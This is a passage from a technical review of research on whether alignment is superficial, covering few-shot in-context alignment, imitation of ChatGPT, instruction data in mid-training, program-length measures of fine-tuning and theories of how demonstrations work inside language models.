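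The printed examples are less impressive. The model explained well how to play kickball, but it answered the question about state names with general facts about the United States. When a user asked for actors who started on Broadway, it listed shows and films. The last two answers stayed on topic but didn't do what the user wanted, as we would expect on the imitation reading.

All these comparisons were also against a weak model, judging by how poorly LIMA-trained models do on IFEval. Coming close to its performance shows that a base model needs little help to give relevant answers, but not that it can meet precise requirements, which AlpacaEval doesn't test systematically.

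### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues used far more data in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and were more sceptical of the results. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-1 models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

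The trained models picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, an untrained Llama model also did so 13% of the time. After the most training, this rose to 81%, compared with 83% when ChatGPT answered a second time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One trained model gave a completely wrong explanation of a machine learning technique, but organized it as ChatGPT had, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

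The researchers then tested factual knowledge on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | Llama-1 7B | Llama-1 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompts | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Broad training on ChatGPT's answers didn't improve performance on exam questions or programming either, while a larger base model did better on all three tests. The drop on Natural Questions may partly reflect the scoring, which required an exact match and so favoured brief answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. The models trained on short factual questions can't have seen the answers to most of the test questions in training, so they may have improved mainly by learning to state briefly what they already knew.

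Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that abilities come mainly from pre-training, and that light fine-tuning teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has. They also found that their trained models followed instructions far better than the base models. However, they reject the idea that high ratings show equal ability. Raters without expert knowledge missed errors that were stated confidently, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

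That warning also applies to demonstrations in a prompt, since URIAL's examples show the model the same numbered lists and closing summaries, and much of the evidence for URIAL comes from GPT-4's ratings. Their concern that training a model on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess applies less clearly, because three demonstrations give the model much less opportunity to learn that habit. ChatGPT was a more capable model, so its lead in knowledge is little evidence of whether tuning adds an ability to follow instructions that the same base model lacks.

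### Instruction data inside base models

These experiments would be weaker evidence that little training is enough if the base models had already seen large numbers of instructions and answers. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between general pre-training and tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training data often include text formatted as instructions. A model that has been through this stage is usually still called a base model.

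*Olmo 3* (2025), AI2's paper on its open models, lists every source in a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. About 6% is instruction data, including 1.45 million documents from an instruction-tuning dataset, over a thousand times the number of examples in LIMA. Another 8% is written-out reasoning, and 14% is synthetic questions and answers. AI2 included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for later tuning.

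Chat data influenced the earlier stage too. AI2 trained a classifier to score web pages for quality, and its examples of good text included chatbot conversations. AI2 then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Pages that read like an assistant's answers therefore probably made up a larger share of the training text than of the web.

Other developers have also included instruction data in mid-training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mid-training pool for the earlier OLMo 2 contained 17 billion tokens of it. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one model whose final stage was 20% instruction-style data, and reports that the developers of MiniCPM mixed fine-tuning data into a stage of 20 billion tokens. When developers don't publish their data, outsiders can only guess what it contains. *Benchmark of stylistic variation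 in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it.

### Base models that answer a bare question

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such data in base models' behaviour. They gave several models 500 mathematics questions with no other text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or continued it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

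They also measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests with different prompts.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Four demonstrations | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's chat layout | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Layout used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Both models did best with the question alone, and demonstrations made them considerably worse. Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the pre-training data for Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on each question and answer joined as one text, which would make them resemble tuned models from the start. They did not test this by training a model without the pairs. If they are right, this also affects several of the recent token comparisons, which used Qwen base models to show how much a base model can already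 do.

### Two meanings of "without training"

Saying that a base model follows instructions without training may mean that its weights don't need to change after release, or that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce the ability. If pre-training included instruction data, the first claim can still be true, but the model's success is no longer evidence for the second.

The definition of a base model doesn't settle which claim an experiment tests. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned web documents into instructions with answers, about three pairs per document, and pre-trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on them. These models were trained only to predict text, but all of that text consisted of instructions and answers.

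The claim about ordinary text therefore depends on older models and on models whose developers kept such data out. Askell and colleagues' models date from 2021, before the web contained any ChatGPT conversations. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data, whereas they could not be sure about Llama-2. Training on answers alone worked about equally well for both models. But each win rate compares a model with a tuned version of itself, so the similar figures don't mean that the two models were equally good at following instructions.

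Researchers could test more directly whether in-context alignment depends on instruction data by giving the same demonstrations to two newer base models, both versions of Arcee AI's 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. TrueBase is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into pre-training, before any instruction data, and the ordinary base model comes from the end of the same run, at 17 trillion. VentureBeat reports that developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases that TrueBase skips. If TrueBase did as well as the ordinary model, instruction data would be unnecessary for in-context alignment. If it did worse, the cause could be either the lack of instruction data or the other training it missed in the last 7 trillion tokens.

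## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

Zhou and colleagues called alignment superficial partly because a thousand examples seemed to be enough to achieve it. Critics have since measured the effect of tuning by test scores, computing time and which part of the network has to change, and they think the effect is more than superficial. In 2026 Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to compare these arguments using one measure, the number of bits of information that a pre-trained model needs to do a task well.

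### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100 examples, then 500, and so on up to 10,000 where the data allowed. They trained separately for school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer, and scored the models on standard tests instead of asking a judge which answer was better. The score $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

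$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. Such a curve never goes flat, although a real score has to stop at 100%. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

The researchers also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand examples of the task itself. They then used GPT-4o to choose between the two models' answers.

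| Test | Correct, LIMA examples | Correct, task examples | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred the task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o's judgments overwhelmingly favored the model that was usually wrong. Zhou and colleagues had also used a model to rate answers for helpfulness when they found that extra data did not help.

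GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues infer that models do not get all their capabilities from pre-training, because they can improve their reasoning in later training, "or learn to apply it effectively". The second possibility considerably weakens their argument, because a base model that could already reason, but unreliably, would also improve steadily with more training.

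Raghavendra and colleagues' test of new knowledge is ambiguous in the same way. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pre-training data end. Training on multi-step questions that contained none of this news raised the model's accuracy on direct questions about the events from 8% to 32%, so the model must have stored or been able to guess some answers that it had failed to give. They then supplied the news, and they report that the trained model learned and used it better than the base model did.

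### Lambert's objection

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he was still revising in September 2026, Lambert (2025) accepts that a base model contains a great deal of unused ability. He compares it to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps all season while making the car much faster in other ways. He cites OLMoE, a small AI2 model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 when AI2 changed only its post-training (the stages of training that follow pre-training).

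He still calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can improve results on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. Different data can change a model far more. For instance, reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems leads a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and also raises its scores on other reasoning tests.

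Lambert has also become more cautious about elicitation. An earlier blog version of the argument, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, treats the success of reinforcement learning as the best support for the idea, because training on a few thousand problems improved mathematical performance more than training on millions of worked solutions. In the book, he now expects the idea to hold only for lighter post-training, since developers use a growing share of their computing for this stage. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of what its base model took to train, and the amounts have grown considerably since.

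### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where in the network a change takes place. At each position, a language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer, a matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token, $Wh$. Chen and colleagues left the rest of a base model alone and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to this last step, so that the base model's predictions came as close as possible to those of its chat version:

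$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}+\Delta W}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the question and the answer up to position $t$. The correction can change which words the model favours, but not how it combines the earlier words. Whatever the correction recovers counts as superficial.

| Llama-2 version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | True and informative answers, 7B | True and informative answers, 13B |
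|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base model, new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain on tests of toxic and harmful answers, where URIAL came close. The remaining gap in mathematics is evidence that alignment is more than superficial in this sense.

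One problem was to find the total price of several dozen pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens, and got \$203. With the new output layer, it set out the steps and multiplied correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues take this error as a sign that the model was still worse at reasoning and at using its context. The base model also favoured the wrong digit when given the chat model's correct working, so a better layout alone would not have helped here. This is only one example, and the scores don't show how many of the remaining errors are like it.

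### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues drop the question of where the change takes place and ask how large it has to be. They borrow from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much information a string contains by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Their version replaces the string with a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, and the exact output with a target score $\delta$. For a task $T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

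$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{length of } P \;:\; \text{average score of } P \text{ using } \theta \text{ is at least } \delta\,\}.$$

It is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score $\delta$ when it can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to contain a working knowledge of English and a way of planning a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. A good model already has most of that in its weights $\theta$.

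The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one if that program can use a pre-trained model. The older arguments relied on small datasets, small changes to the weights and good prompts. This claim covers all three, because each is a way of writing a short program.

| What the program adds to the model | What it contains | What counts towards its length |
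|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Compressed examples, sometimes with instructions | The script and the compressed text |
| A small dataset | Compressed examples, on which the program trains the model before it answers | The script and the compressed text |
| An adapter (a few extra weights, added to the model's own) | The values of those weights | The script and usually 16 bits per weight |

The programs are in Python, and standard software libraries don't count toward their length. The model is used to compress the text, so a token with probability $p$ under the model takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A worked example of 100 tokens might take 100 bits if the model predicts it well, while the same text in an ordinary file would take around 3,000. An adapter with a million weights would take 16 million bits.

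### 4,358 bits of help with mathematics

The researchers used three open models from 2025, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B. For most experiments they took each model from the end of its first training stage, before the mid-training in which developers often add instruction data. On GSM8K, the unaided models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

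Most of those bits encode the script, which takes 3,704 bits in a program with a prompt and 2,832 in one with a small dataset. That leaves between about 650 and 1,530 bits for the examples. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the examples amount to little more than one bit per problem at most. They can't contain the answers, and they could hardly teach the model arithmetic. Nearly everything the model needed to solve these problems must have been in its weights already, which strongly supports the elicitation reading on this task. The examples may have shown it how to set out its working, or just how to state a final answer in the form the scoring program expects.

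Further gains required much longer programs. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one image from a well-known dataset, raised the same model's accuracy only to 78.4%, and the longest programs did not do much better. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.63 to 34.43.

Across the tasks, prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, though the gains were generally modest. Small datasets did better at medium lengths, and adapters did best at the longest. A prompt is thus an efficient way to add a little information, but other methods work better when a task needs more.

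### Instruction following before and after tuning

To test instruction following, the researchers measured how often a model obeyed the checkable rules in IFEval. IFEval has no training set, so they made one with 37,000 examples. They had a reasoning model trained on such rules write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts, and kept the correct answers.

With random weights in place of pre-trained ones, the best score they found for Olmo3-7B was 26.6%. In the earlier IFEval results, Llama-2-7B scored no higher, with or without URIAL, on a slightly different measure. If a network that has learned nothing from pre-training can reach this level, such scores are little evidence that a model follows instructions.

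With the pre-trained weights, the best score was 68.5%, reached by a program of about $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits, or 3 megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of the 23.7 terabytes of text used to pre-train Olmo3-7B, but far more than a typical prompt contains. Programs of $10^5$ bits scored well below the maximum.

When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started instead from tuned versions of the same models, extra length beyond about $10^4$ bits made almost no difference to the score. On IFEval, the length that Olmo3-7B needed for a near-maximal score fell by a factor of about 2,500. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 49.6% to 70.5%. They conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that post-training reduces the information needed to reach it.

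The collapse in program length does not show where the ability came from. The programs would also have become shorter if tuning had taught the models something entirely new, because the new material would be in the weights and would no longer count toward the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. To separate the effect of that data from a more general one, the researchers also ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a reasoning dataset.

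Their other main caveat is that all these lengths are upper bounds. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so a shorter program may always exist. The largest bounds can be almost uninformative. For example, SmolLM3's mathematics score kept rising until $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, enough to replace all of its roughly three billion weights.

### The replies to the critics

Both Lambert and Raghavendra's team took the hypothesis to mean that a little tuning should bring a model close to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the required length depends on the target score, and that on some tasks a very high score may require any amount of information. A model can need little information to do a task fairly well but much more to do it perfectly, as Olmo3-32B's results in mathematics suggest.

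This defends the hypothesis partly by weakening it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose these thresholds. Without them, it is hard to name a result that would refute the hypothesis.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that superficial knowledge need not sit in the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, so a correction to all of them takes some 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. An adapter spread through the network can be far smaller and work better. The mathematics gap that Chen and colleagues found therefore shows the limits of changing one layer, and a small change elsewhere might have closed it.

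Lambert's point about computing needs a different answer, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and not the work of finding it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a very small program can take a lot of computing to find. The researchers adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding fixed patterns of change to its weight matrices. Each pattern combines the matrix's own strongest directions in random proportions. The researchers trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, which set how much of each pattern to add. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. During training, the model wrote about 90,000 solutions, four for each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes.

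Ordinary fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a model that learns from worked solutions has to absorb every token, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit however long the attempt. A developer can therefore use enormous amounts of computing on reinforcement learning and still add little information to the model.

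The experiment is weaker evidence about base models, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already tuned and may have seen similar problems in training. The model's score before the experiment is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper uses a different team's measurement of that score, 88.2% on GSM8K, and reports 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The gains on harder problems are larger. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained.

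### Whether a small missing part amounts to understanding

A short program can supply an ability that the model lacked. IFEval includes instructions such as answering only in lowercase letters or without commas. In Python, `.lower()` turns any text into lowercase and takes 64 bits. With some more code to spot the relevant requests, a short script could make a model obey the lowercase rule every time without improving its understanding of the instruction. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not write such scripts, but their definition allows them. A short program is much less likely to supply the ability to do school mathematics, since nobody knows how to fit reading and planning into a few hundred bytes.

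One way to tell the two cases apart is to watch how a model learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the problem that before training "a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one". They measure how much a particular training run writes into the weights:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

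Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode the $i$-th training answer just before the model learns from it, and $L$ is the average number still needed for a new answer after training. If four answers take 9, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and new answers afterwards take 4, the model has absorbed $(9 - 4) + (5 - 4) = 6$ bits that help it with new cases. A researcher can calculate this from an ordinary training run, unlike the length of the shortest program. Donoway and colleagues argue that bringing out an old ability and teaching a new one produce different patterns as the data grow, and that learning a format shows up as a brief effect at the start. They make the case mainly with simplified examples, so it still needs testing on base models learning to follow instructions.

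For in-context alignment, a program is short enough only if it fits in a prompt. URIAL's prompt has 1,011 tokens, or about 10,000 bits at a generous 10 bits per token. The best IFEval program found for Olmo3-7B is 2,500 times as long. Someone may find a much shorter one, but the measurements so far support the elicitation reading much better for school mathematics than for following exact instructions.

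## Theories and measurements of what demonstrations do inside the model

Researchers have different theories about how a prompt of a few thousand bits can greatly change a base model's behavior. One theory is that demonstrations help the model work out what kind of document it is continuing. Another is that they act as a brief round of training that doesn't change the weights. Both theories come from work on tasks much simpler than answering users' questions. Other researchers have looked for the effect of demonstrations in the model's activations.

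### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document tends to keep to one pattern. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call such a hidden pattern a concept. A model that predicts text well has to work out the concept from what it has read so far, and its prediction is then an average over all possible concepts:

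$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the first two lines make it probable that the text pairs names with nationalities, so the model completes the third with "Polish". The model had already learned the pattern and Curie's nationality, and it used the examples only to identify which pattern to apply.

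In-context alignment fits this theory if "transcript of a helpful assistant" is one of the concepts. Suppose this concept has a probability of 1% when the prompt is a question with no demonstrations, and each demonstration is 20 times as likely in such a transcript as in any other text. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds by 20, so three demonstrations raise them from 1:99 to 8,000:99.

| Demonstrations | Probability of "transcript of a helpful assistant" |
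|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 98.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

The fourth demonstration can add very little, which could explain why the gains from demonstrations level off early. The theory also implies a ceiling. If the model would give a good answer 60% of the time in an assistant transcript and 5% of the time elsewhere, three demonstrations raise the overall rate from about 6% to 59%, but more can't raise it above 60%. Exceeding that would require changing what the model predicts an assistant would write.

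The numbers in this example are invented, and the ratings of real answers kept rising until the prompt held 20 or 30 random demonstrations. This may be because each real demonstration carries less evidence than those in the example, or because the later ones help the model narrow down what sort of assistant the prompt shows.

The theory can also explain why extra single-turn demonstrations made answers to follow-up questions worse. These demonstrations are evidence that the prompt is a list of unrelated questions and answers, as well as evidence that it is an assistant transcript.

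The theory that the model selects a concept it learned in pre-training is compatible with both the elicitation reading and the imitation reading, because it leaves open what the concept contains. The concept could be "text in which someone does what the user asks", which would support the elicitation reading, or just "friendly text with numbered lists about the topic of the question", which would support the imitation reading.

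### What the inference theory assumes

Xie and colleagues prove their main result for artificial text. A hidden Markov model generates each document by moving randomly between unseen states and emitting a token at each step. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. They assume that the language model has learned the distribution of this text perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt also occurs in pre-training. Each example has a fixed length and a one-token answer.

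A prompt of separate examples is odd text even so. Biographies rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires that each example contain more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. For the true concept $\theta^*$, any rival $\theta$ and examples of $k$ tokens, the condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

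The left side adds up how differently the two concepts predict each token, and the right side bounds the error from the start of each example and from the separators. When the condition holds, the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet. If this carries over to real conversations, a single long demonstration could supply a lot of evidence, as it seemed to when Askell and colleagues compared one example conversation with fourteen.

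Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of such text, with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when its tokens followed one another at random, and when prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. If language models worked the same way, demonstrations could bring out only the kinds of assistant that resemble something in pre-training. The limit may be looser in practice. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers (the type of network used in all the models discussed here) behaved like Bayesian predictors even on kinds of function absent from their pre-training.

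Language models may not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which roughly requires that a model's forecasts not drift on average as it adds data drawn from its own predictions. Any Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information. Even so, a model could still roughly weigh up kinds of document, which is all the explanation of early levelling requires.

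### Demonstrations as implicit training

The rival theory compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the error on some examples. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues study linear regression, where the task is to find a rule $y = Wx$ from examples. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on $N$ examples changes $W$ by

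$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose $W$ starts at 0, the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and $\eta$ is 0.4. The step gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. A network can make the same prediction without changing any weights by multiplying each example's $y$ by how well its $x$ matches the new $x$, adding the results, and scaling the sum by 0.2: $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 6$. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position draw on earlier ones, does something close to this. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make an attention layer perform such a step, and report that small attention-only transformers trained on simple regression tasks learn the same solution.

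Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. If $q$ represents the current token and $x'_i$ the tokens of the demonstrations, they write the output of attention as

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^{\top}\Big)\, q = (W_0 + \Delta W)\, q.$$

$W_0$ stands for what attention would do without demonstrations, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ are weights the model already has. The demonstrations thus enter the formula exactly as a change of weights would. Dai and colleagues derived the formula by leaving out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions adding up to 1. Real models use the softmax, so the formula is an approximation.

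Dai and colleagues then compared prompting with actual fine-tuning on the same examples, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification tasks. Prompting correctly answered more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. But prompting was much more accurate overall, so it would have answered many of them correctly anyway. On one sentiment task, the smaller model with demonstrations was right 92.7% of the time overall and 91.8% on the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning moved attention outputs in similar directions. The average similarity was 0.19 for one model and 0.23 for the other, on a scale where random changes scored about 0 and identical directions would score 1.

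### Objections to the training theory

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this measure can mislead. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs before comparing them, which can give even two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25 if they are large enough. Without the rescaling, untrained models scored about as high as the trained one, even though untrained models can't learn from demonstrations. On a corrected comparison of the models' attention patterns, the trained model scored clearly higher on some tasks and the same or lower on others.

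Deutch and colleagues also point out that demonstrations and fine-tuning differ in how information flows. With demonstrations, what happens in one layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using errors passed back through all the later ones. When they trained each layer separately to remove this difference, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

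In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raise another objection to the regression results by separating the claim that some transformer can carry out gradient descent from the claim that ordinary language models do. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because they train a network directly on series of solved examples. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of certain weights to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, but the real model's weights are far less sparse. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that even for regression, transformers learn a faster method than gradient descent.

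Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while reordering demonstrations changes a model's predictions. Dai and colleagues had trained on one example at a time, which does depend on order, but prompting was still more sensitive to it. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the 512-example result as comparable to prompting with a few examples.

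The evidence that real language models train themselves on their demonstrations is therefore weak. Stronger evidence would still not show that in-context alignment teaches a model a new ability. Training a base model on poems can make it answer ordinary questions, so even if three demonstrations did act like three training examples, they could be bringing out an ability the model already had, or passing on a style. The two theories are also compatible, because a model could use something like gradient descent to work out which concept applies.

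### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, suggest that both theories describe something real. They distinguish task recognition, in which demonstrations identify a task the model can already do, from task learning, in which the model learns a new rule from the demonstrations. They changed the labels in classification tasks to separate the two.

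| Labels | Example | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The movie is great": positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "The movie is great": negative | Recognition only |
| Arbitrary symbols, with no description of the task | "The movie is great": 1 | Learning only |

The researchers drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt, so the model could not have learned it in pre-training. They used 16 datasets and base models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

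With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight demonstrations, scored about 10 points above chance. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained little from more demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct labels. Accuracy with symbols rose more slowly on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another than on judging sentiment.

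In-context alignment mostly resembles task recognition. With three demonstrations, answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs. A model would not need the questions if it only had to recognise that the task was to answer questions. Three demonstrations also improve replies on far more subjects than a model could learn about from them.

Conveying one person's preferences looks more like task learning, because the model has to infer the rule behind that person's choices, which it could not have known beforehand. If Pan and colleagues' results carry over, larger base models should be better at this, and extra demonstrations should keep helping for longer than they do with general helpfulness. Pan and colleagues tested only classification, and they concede that a model may handle arbitrary symbols by relating them to concepts it already has, which would make task learning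 an advanced form of recognition.

A model's pre-training may also favour one ability over the other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that models with stronger competition were worse at in-context learning. When they combined the two abilities adaptively, two small models outperformed one with more than twice the parameters.

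### Moving the effect of a prompt without its text

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. If demonstrations identify a task, some of these numbers should encode which task it is, and putting them into a model run without the demonstrations should make it do the task. *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2023 studies that did this. Hendel and colleagues took a "task vector" from the hidden states of a model given demonstrations, then inserted it when the model ran without them. Todd and colleagues took a "function vector" from attention outputs, choosing it by its measured effect on the model's answers, and added it to the hidden states.

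In both cases the vector could replace the demonstrations on simple tasks. This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the researchers changed the internal state and the behaviour changed with it. The result also fits task recognition well, since a single vector can hold enough information to identify a task the model already knows, but probably not enough to teach it much. However, following an instruction for such a simple task involves little more than carrying out the right task, which isn't true of a request with several conditions.

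Liu and colleagues looked for something similar in open-ended answers. They took 100 conversations from a tuning dataset and measured how far demonstrations shifted Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities at each position. The shift was large at the separator (the few tokens that mark the end of the question) and in the first tokens of the answer, but small later in the answer. Two different sets of demonstrations produced very similar predictions at the separator and at the start of the answer, so what the model had extracted from them by that point was largely common to both sets.

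That measurement uses a fixed text, so it has the same weakness as the token comparisons between base and tuned models. But the researchers also had the base models generate their own responses. In one version, the demonstrations were in the context only while the model generated the first ten tokens. In another, the researchers left the demonstrations out and replaced the separator's hidden states in the earlier layers with those from a run that included the demonstrations. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

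| Help given to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 33.7% | 43.3% |
| Copied hidden states | 36.5% | 53.6% | 61.2% |
| Demonstrations for the first 10 tokens | 42.1% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Both of these | 45.9% | 62.8% | 66.4% |
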